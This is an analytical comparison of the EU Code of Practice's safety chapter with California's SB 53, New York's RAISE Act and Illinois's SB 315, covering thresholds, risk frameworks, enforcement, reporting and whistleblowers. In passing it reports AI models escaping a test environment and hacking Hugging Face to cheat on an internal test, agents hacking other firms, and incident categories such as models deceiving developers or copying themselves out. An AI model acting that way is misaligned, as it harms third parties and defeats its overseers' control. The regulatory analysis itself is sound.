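# The EU Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter compared with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

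## Which rules apply to which developer

Since 2024 the European Union and several American states have adopted rules for the companies that train the most capable AI models. Under all these rules, a developer writes a document, called a framework, that explains how it assesses and limits severe risks. It then follows the framework and tells a public authority when something goes wrong. The duties apply to the model, the trained system underneath products such as chatbots, rather than to any particular use of it.

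In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act sets binding duties for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the EU market. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Chapter), published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time as New York's and adds a requirement for outside audits.

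### Legal force

Article 55 requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure. Signing the Chapter is voluntary. A company that signs it (a signatory) commits to meeting these duties in the way the Chapter describes.

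Under Article 55(2) of the Act, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised technical standard for the purpose. Commentators often say that signing creates a "presumption of conformity", which would require the European Commission to treat a signatory as compliant until it could show otherwise, but Article 55(2) reserves that presumption for companies that follow a harmonised standard. The Code's statement of objectives also says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing therefore gives a provider a recognised way to demonstrate compliance and a known list of things to do. A smaller benefit is that the Commission must take commitments made under a code into account when it sets the amount of a fine under Article 101. A company that doesn't sign must devise and demonstrate its own "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

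Not signing the Code may give a company less freedom than this suggests, because the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, may judge the company against the Code's content anyway. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, writes that the Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

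The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the EU AI Act. Its refusal changed how it must prove compliance, but not its duties under Article 55. Companies can still join, so the list may have changed since August 2025.

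Unlike the Code, which developers can choose whether to sign, the American statutes bind every developer that meets their definitions. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). That version's main definitions are almost identical in wording to SB 53's, so the two laws can mostly be treated together on the question of which developers they cover.

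### The tests for coverage

All these rules treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a stand-in for how capable, and so how dangerous, the model might be. They measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the "high-impact capabilities" that make it a model with systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission. The provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as one with systemic risk. The provider's revenue is not a factor in the test.

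The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* were among the first to doubt that 10^25 is still the right threshold. In a statement accompanying the Chapter, they said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the duties, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, set up a quick way to contest the presumption, and consider tests based on capability as well as computation. Their concern is reasonable because the Act defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced models, and as computing gets cheaper, less advanced models will also pass a fixed threshold.

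Both states set the compute threshold ten times higher than the EU does and add a revenue test. Under SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose one) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties fall on large frontier developers. New York uses the same thresholds but expressly covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research.

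California and New York both count the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the original training run, so a model can cross the compute threshold after its first release. Both also include affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory controlled by a rich parent company counts as a large developer. Neither statute lets a developer avoid its rules by arguing that a model above the threshold is harmless.

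California's definitions may also change. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change them. The department must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, but the legislature would have to make any change.

### Three developers

Suppose that three companies each offer a model in the EU, California and New York.

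The first company has trained its model with 3×10^25 FLOP, three times the EU threshold. It must therefore notify the Commission and meet all the duties of Article 55, unless it succeeds in contesting the presumption. It can use the Chapter to show that it complies. It has no duties under the California and New York laws, whatever its revenue, because its model has used less than a third of the computation that would make it a frontier model. The model would cross the state threshold if the company added more than 7×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. This company would also gain most if the Commission raised its threshold.

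The second company has $400 million in revenue, no affiliates, and a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP. In the EU, Article 55 applies in full regardless of the company's revenue, because the model's training compute is twenty times the threshold. The Chapter allows small and mid-sized firms to comply in simplified ways, but their duties are the same. In both states, the company is a frontier developer but not a large frontier developer. When it deploys a new model, it must publish a short transparency report with details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to write a framework or publish any summary of its risk assessments.

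The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows penalties only against a "large frontier developer" that breaks the rules, and California's penalty clause has the same limit. The second company, in the middle tier, therefore has duties under both statutes but faces no fine under either for breaching them. New York's Act also rules out private lawsuits over violations. This can be seen as deliberate lenience towards smaller firms, but it means that the company's most important duty, reporting incidents, depends largely on its own good faith.

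The third company has the same model and $20 billion in revenue. Its European duties are the same as the second company's, but in California and New York it has the full set of duties. It must publish a framework, follow it, and review it every year. It must also publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role. It must regularly send state officials confidential summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. New York also requires it to register.

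Registration means filing a disclosure statement with an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Under section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its contacts for official inquiries, and its owners. A private company must list everyone who holds 5% or more, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only holders of 50% or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or any reported fact materially changes. The office publishes a list of those who have filed, and the companies between them pay the cost of running the scheme. Although the scheme looks a little like licensing, "registration"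 is the better word because the section gives the office no power to refuse a filing because it thinks a model unsafe.

### The risks covered

The European definition of systemic risk is open-ended. Under the Act, the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, which covers the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. Signatories must also look for any other systemic risks their model might pose.

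The states use a closed list with a numerical floor. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
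- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Information already publicly available in similar form does not count, nor does lawful activity by the federal government. Neither state treats a fall in share value as property damage.

The most obvious omission from the state laws is manipulation. A model that could sway a national election falls within the Chapter but outside both state laws, however many voters it reaches. The state definition covers a cyberattack that the model conducts with no meaningful human oversight. It seems to exclude an attack by a criminal gang that uses a model as a skilled assistant and directs it at every step, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion, whereas the Chapter's cyber offence risk includes helping human attackers.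 This difference is important because much of the near-term danger probably comes from humans and models working together. The state definition also excludes an autonomous attack that could foreseeably do $800 million of damage, because that is below the $1 billion threshold.

One advantage of the closed list is that a developer can tell in advance what it has to assess, and a court can tell whether it did. The European wording leaves more to judgement, so a company and the AI Office could disagree in good faith about whether a new danger is systemic.

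### Enforcers and penalties

The position in December 2026 is as follows.

| Rules | Enforcer | From | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | European Commission, through the AI Office | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement powers 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | California attorney general | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
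| RAISE Act, general duties | New York attorney general | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| RAISE Act, disclosure statement | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of costs |

Illinois has the same ceilings as New York's general duties, $1 million and then $3 million.

For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million, because 3% of its revenue is more than €15 million. It would have to commit 201 separate violations in New York before the possible penalties exceeded that sum. For the company with $400 million, 3% is only $12 million, so the €15 million figure applies instead. These are all maximums, and actual fines may be much lower. A $3 million penalty is 0.015% of the larger company's yearly revenue, and it seems very unlikely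 that the money alone would change a decision about a major release, though publicity might.

The Commission also has non-financial powers to demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, and order corrective measures, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The same article describes the AI Omnibus, an amending law that postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The powers over general-purpose models still took effect on 2 August 2026.

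The AI Office used these powers quickly. Mätzler recounts that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies had received them. The requests followed a run of security incidents at leading laboratories. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By mid-October the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Lawyers dispute whether the Act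 covers such conduct. No fine has become public so far, so nobody yet knows how the Commission will treat a signatory that falls short.

New York is still setting up the bodies that will apply the RAISE Act. DIGIT, the office that will run the scheme, made its first full-time hire only in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). It opened its registration portal on 10 November, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for large frontier developers to register. On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit called ASSET to lead enforcement of the Act, headed by Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from her office's Economic Justice Division. The unit was still hiring when James announced it, and StateScoop's *New York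 attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) lists consumer privacy, digital scams and the state's chatbot laws among its other work. Unless a federal effort to override state AI laws succeeds, large developers will be subject to both bodies from 1 January 2027.

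## Writing the framework and deciding whether to release a model

Under any of these rules, a developer must first write its framework. The European and American requirements have much in common, and a company can write one document for both. They differ on who decides whether the framework is good enough and what a company must do when a model is more dangerous than its safeguards can handle.

### The Chapter's sequence

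Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's Chapter requires a framework to describe, at a high level, how the signatory company assesses and mitigates systemic risks. The framework must define risk tiers and outline the mitigations needed at each. It must also estimate when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached, and explain whether outsiders such as governments influence decisions to go ahead with a model. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

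The company starts its assessment of a particular model by identifying the model's risks. It takes the four risks the Chapter names, searches for others, and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm. It then gathers evidence about each risk, including from tests of the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". The company must complete this full assessment before the model goes on the market. It must also run lighter tests at points it has set in advance, for example whenever training has used a certain amount of computation.

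Measure 4.1 requires the company to define risk tiers and use them to decide whether the risks are acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests can understate a model's abilities and users can find ways around safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, the company may go on developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations and repeat the assessment.

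Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access only to vetted users. These mitigations must withstand attempts to defeat them. Commitment 6 covers security mitigations, which protect the model from theft and tampering.

The framework and the main methods of assessment must be at least "state of the art", which the Chapter defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice. A signatory therefore can't defend a weak method just by showing that its competitors use it. But the Chapter sets no common limit on, say, biological risk, so each company sets its own and has to justify it.

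### The states' ten topics

Section 22757.12(a) of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics:

1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
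4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from tampering and theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that all this actually happens;
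10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

New York's list is almost word for word the same as California's, but its introductory sentence is stricter. California requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's text requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. A company could probably satisfy California with a paragraph of general principles on a topic. New York's wording gives the attorney general a better argument that such a paragraph is too thin, although "in detail" is undefined.

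Neither state sets a minimum standard for the developer's approach. A framework must explain how the developer sets its thresholds, but the developer can set them high or low, and no provision requires it to stop when a model crosses one. Both statutes require the developer to "comply with" the framework it has published, which makes its promises legally binding, whatever they are. The Chapter also regulates what the developer has to promise.

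### A model that crosses the threshold too early

Suppose a large frontier developer that has signed the Chapter is a month from releasing a model, and its tests show that the model has crossed the biological-weapons threshold in the developer's framework. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, which the company published in May 2026 to meet both SB 53 and the Chapter, a model reaches the second tier if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The hypothetical developer has built a filter to block this help, but its testers can still get past it.

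Under the Chapter, crossing the threshold doesn't by itself forbid release, because good safeguards may make a dangerous model's risk acceptable. Here the safeguards don't work, so it is hard to see how the company could find the risk acceptable with a safety margin. It would have to fix the filter and repeat the assessment before release, or release the model only to vetted users, if that made the risk acceptable. Measure 4.2 also covers development and use, so the company could not simply postpone the launch and keep developing and using the model internally as before.

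In California and New York, whether a company may release a model whose risk it considers unacceptable depends on what it wrote in its framework. OpenAI's framework says that if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, the model "is not deployed" without further mitigations. A company with that sentence in its framework would break the law by releasing the model without them. If the framework said only that the company "may consider" a delay, releasing the model would not breach the framework. The company would still have to summarise its risk assessment and the results in its transparency report, and could not mislead the public about the danger.

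The company might also raise the threshold in its framework before releasing the model. Both states allow this, provided that the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Neither statute requires the justification to be a good one, or requires publication before the release. Read literally, they would let a company change its framework, release the model the next day and publish the new version and justification four weeks later. An attorney general could reply that the company must comply with its *published* framework, so the old text applies until the new one is published, but the statutes don't settle this.

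Changing the framework is harder under the Chapter. A signatory must record how and why it changed the framework and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The new version must still be state of the art and justify its tiers, so lowering the standard can break the commitment. But to establish a breach, the AI Office would in practice have to win an argument about contested science against a company that knows the model far better.

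An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a firmer rule. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed in June 2025, barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model's autonomous criminal conduct. The developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment, and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. In the example, the state could have tried to stop the release however the company had worded its framework.

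The 2026 text replaced that article with one that contains neither the ban nor the separate duty to have safeguards. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its own framework, but the Act no longer mentions injunctions. The old ban was the only provision in the New York law that would have limited how dangerous a released model could be, though a developer could not have known in advance what a court would call unreasonable.

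OpenAI faced a similar situation in August 2026, though the risk was cyberattacks rather than biology. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an older safety policy that it keeps alongside the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the policy required.

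Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by 18 August the company was rewriting the policy itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The model came out within days, with limits on access to its most powerful cyber tools, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The episode is some evidence that a company's own rules can slow it down even when delay harms its interests. But the delay was short, and OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

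Astra may also have reached the highest published cyber tier in the framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators. That tier, Tier 3, has almost the same wording as the Critical level, so if Astra is Critical, it has presumably reached Tier 3. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI would therefore need to add a higher tier, unless the fuller version of the framework that it keeps for the AI Office already has one.

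### Security and internal use

The Chapter requires signatories to be able to keep out, at a minimum, a non-state group roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The Chapter assumes the group has substantial hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. Signatories must also guard against insiders, including AI models trying to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

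Appendix 4 lists the security measures. A signatory must keep a register of every device that stores the weights of an unreleased model, encrypt those weights to a set standard, and review who has access to them at least every six months. It must also run background checks on staff with access and keep models in isolated computing environments. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

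California and New York require only that the framework cover the developer's practices for securing unreleased weights. A plan to keep out a lone amateur meets this requirement as fully as a plan to keep out a foreign intelligence service, although the company must then follow the plan it wrote. The Chapter's minimum is much more useful, but it may be becoming outdated. If a model such as Astra can plan and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets from a general instruction, a few people using it may be able to do the work of ten professionals. The Chapter partly addresses this by requiring companies to consider their models' expected capabilities when they set their security goal.

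The rules also differ on models that a company uses only internally. The Chapter defines "use" to include the signatory's own use, and its risk assessments run throughout development. But the full assessment is mainly tied to putting a model on the market, so an unreleased model may get only the lighter tests. The state frameworks must cover internal use in two of their ten topics, but again the laws set no minimum standard. New York's 2025 bill went further by counting a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such as training and evaluation, so its ban on unreasonable risk would have applied inside the company too.

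In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal test. SB 53 doesn't define "internal use", so it is unclear whether a test like this counts as internal use. The next month, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor new models during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development. The article quotes Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warning that such rules could become a "moat" protecting large companies from smaller rivals, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary.

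### Complaints of broken frameworks

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following the company's own rules. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the February complaint, which was about a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company, at that rating, to adding safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

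OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only when a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on indirect tests. It explained its reading in the safety report published with the model, although it could have amended the framework beforehand. That makes the defence look weak, though a court might still accept it if the text really was unclear. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

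The September complaint concerns the newer Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, although the framework sets out tiers for assessing its models. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had published evaluations of both models under the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach.

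For cyberattacks, the missing tier seems mostly a labelling issue, because the Critical rating corresponds to Tier 3. The complaint is stronger on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has long sections on related questions, such as whether the model evades monitoring, so OpenAI did test for this kind of danger. But it has not told the public which tier the results put the model in. OpenAI could point out that its framework promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". That phrase may protect the company in court, but it also weakens the promise.

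Anthropic has two documents as well. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the Midas Project, that the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. In Gallagher's account, the new document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding mitigations to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that policy's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. If Gallagher is right, Anthropic could abandon its best-known safety promise without breaching its compliance framework. The essay is advocacy and picks out the worst cases, but this case follows directly from how SB 53 works.

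### How strong the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group SaferAI, provides the most detailed evidence on the quality of company frameworks. It scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%.

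The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Mitigating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The scores are low partly because the researchers used criteria they call aspirational. They judged what the frameworks contained, not how well the companies carried them out, and much of the scoring was subjective. SaferAI had also helped write the third-placed framework, from the Emirati company G42. The gap between the median and the best existing practice is more informative, because it compares companies with what their competitors already promise. A typical company could triple its score by adopting the best of those commitments.

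Some of the weakest areas are ones the Chapter specifically requires signatories to address. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. A framework with the same gaps might well be lawful under the state laws, as long as it addressed the ten topics and the company followed it.

Defenders of the states' approach argue that legislators can't write good technical standards for a technology that changes this fast. Gallagher attributes this view to the policy writer Dean Ball, who sees SB 53's lack of prescriptive standards as a strength. The approach also makes enforcement simpler in principle, since a court can compare what a company wrote with what it did without deciding how much risk is acceptable. But it rewards companies for promising little and drafting vaguely, because they can be fined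 for breaking precise promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

A strict stopping rule can distort behaviour too. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could force a ruinous delay. He did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. The Chapter puts the same pressure on signatories, who are the first to judge their own models.

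On balance, the Chapter seems better suited to preventing a dangerous release, because a company can't escape the Chapter's stopping rule by promising less. The states' approach has the practical advantage that outsiders can read a company's framework. The Midas Project could bring its complaints because OpenAI's frameworks and safety reports were public. Under the Chapter, a signatory gives its full framework to the AI Office but has to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

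## Reporting on models and incidents, and letting outsiders check

The AI Office learns much more about a signatory's models than any American state official does, but the American public has a right to more information than the European public does.

| Information | Who gets it under the Chapter | Who gets it under the state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment of a released model | The AI Office, in full; the public only in some cases, in summary | The public, in summary |
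| Detailed test results, with samples | The AI Office | Nobody, though Illinois's auditors may see them from 2028 |
| Risks from the company's internal use of its models | The AI Office, in its report on a model that reaches the market | State officials, in confidence, by default every three months |
| Outside testers' role | The AI Office, with the testers' own reports where available | The public, in summary |

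### Reports on models

Commitment 7 of the European Commission's Chapter requires a signatory to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The company must explain in detail why it finds the risks acceptable, name the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to go ahead. It must also describe its safeguards and provide the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything.

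The report includes all evaluation results that help to explain the model's risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official can use these samples to check, for example, whether a model scored low on a biological-weapons test because it lacked the knowledge or because it refused to answer. But if one run in twenty went wrong in some revealing way, five random samples would include none of those runs 77% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

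The company may redact only what national security laws require. The report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The company must update the report when something materially undermines its justification, such as a new ability or a near miss. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

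The Chapter's limited duty to publish a summary applies to Model Reports as well as the framework. The signatory is the first to judge whether a summary is necessary, so it could decide to publish nothing.

The state transparency report is always public. AGORA's text of SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to summarise its risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The developer needn't publish test samples or update the report on a schedule, and it may redact trade secrets if it explains why. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also requires the summaries to be machine-readable. A few honest paragraphs would probably satisfy any of the three states, although leading companies often publish far more in the safety reports they call system cards.

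The states may learn about unreleased models sooner than the AI Office does. Large developers must send the states confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer set that schedule, while New York and Illinois must agree to it. The AI Office is due a Model Report only when a model reaches the market, though the report must describe in general terms how the company's more advanced future models may differ.

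The state summaries cover only the assessments a company chooses to make. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such a reporting duty, without minimum standards for the assessments, encourages companies to assess less. A company's own framework, which must cover internal use, limits this problem somewhat.

They also criticise limits on sharing the summaries. New York expressly lets its office pass the summaries to other government bodies, whereas SB 53's sharing clause mentions only incident and whistleblower reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

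### Testing a model and auditing a company

An outside evaluator tests what a model can do and whether its safeguards work, while a compliance auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require. The Chapter requires outside testing, Illinois will require compliance audits, and California and New York require neither.

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Chapter, both the company's own staff and qualified independent evaluators must test a model. The evaluators can't depend on the company financially or in their management or operations. The company must give them enough time and adequate access, including access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The Chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their express permission, which should make it harder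 to tune a model to pass their tests.

One of the two exceptions lets a company skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been released before the Chapter's publication or have passed a full assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. Companies usually release a new flagship model because it is more capable, so this exception should rarely apply to one.

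The other exception applies if the company has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find qualified evaluators. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and explain the gap in its Model Report. This exception seems easier to abuse, because the company is the first to judge who is qualified.

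A company could comply with the California and New York laws while truthfully stating in its transparency report that no outsider had tested its model, unless it had promised outside testing in its framework.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, although the company may make the auditor read them on the company's premises. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

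Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) misleadingly describes these as "safety audits of frontier AI models". Suppose a framework promises a two-day internal test for biological risk. If the company ran the test, the auditor could confirm it had kept its promise, even if two days was far too short to find anything. An outside evaluator might find a danger the test missed, but wouldn't know whether senior staff had reviewed the results as the framework required.

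The audit covers only the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so the auditor would examine it only as far as the developer makes promises about it in its framework. Still, the audit should make broken promises easier to detect. The Midas Project had to rely on public documents for its complaints against OpenAI, but an auditor can look at internal records.

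### Whistleblowers

California protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the breach or danger exists. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

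Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for SB 53's whistleblower protections. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for risk is probably not a covered employee. But "illusion" seems too strong, because SB 53 preserves every employee's right to report violations under California's general whistleblower law. The engineer has less protection when a model is dangerous but the company has broken no law.

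Illinois's Act uses the same definition of a covered employee and also bans retaliation, but its ban is much harder to enforce. The Act sets no fine for retaliation and creates no right to sue, so an employee who lost a job would have to rely on Illinois's general Whistleblower Act. The RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate published it, has no whistleblower section, so employees have only whatever protection New York's other laws provide.

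The Chapter's wording is broader but weaker. Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists not retaliating as one example. This covers anyone, whatever their role, who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they acquired through their work for the company. The EU's separate whistleblower directive also applies, but the Chapter's chairs and vice-chairs described current legal protections as limited.

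### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to, or theft or modification of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

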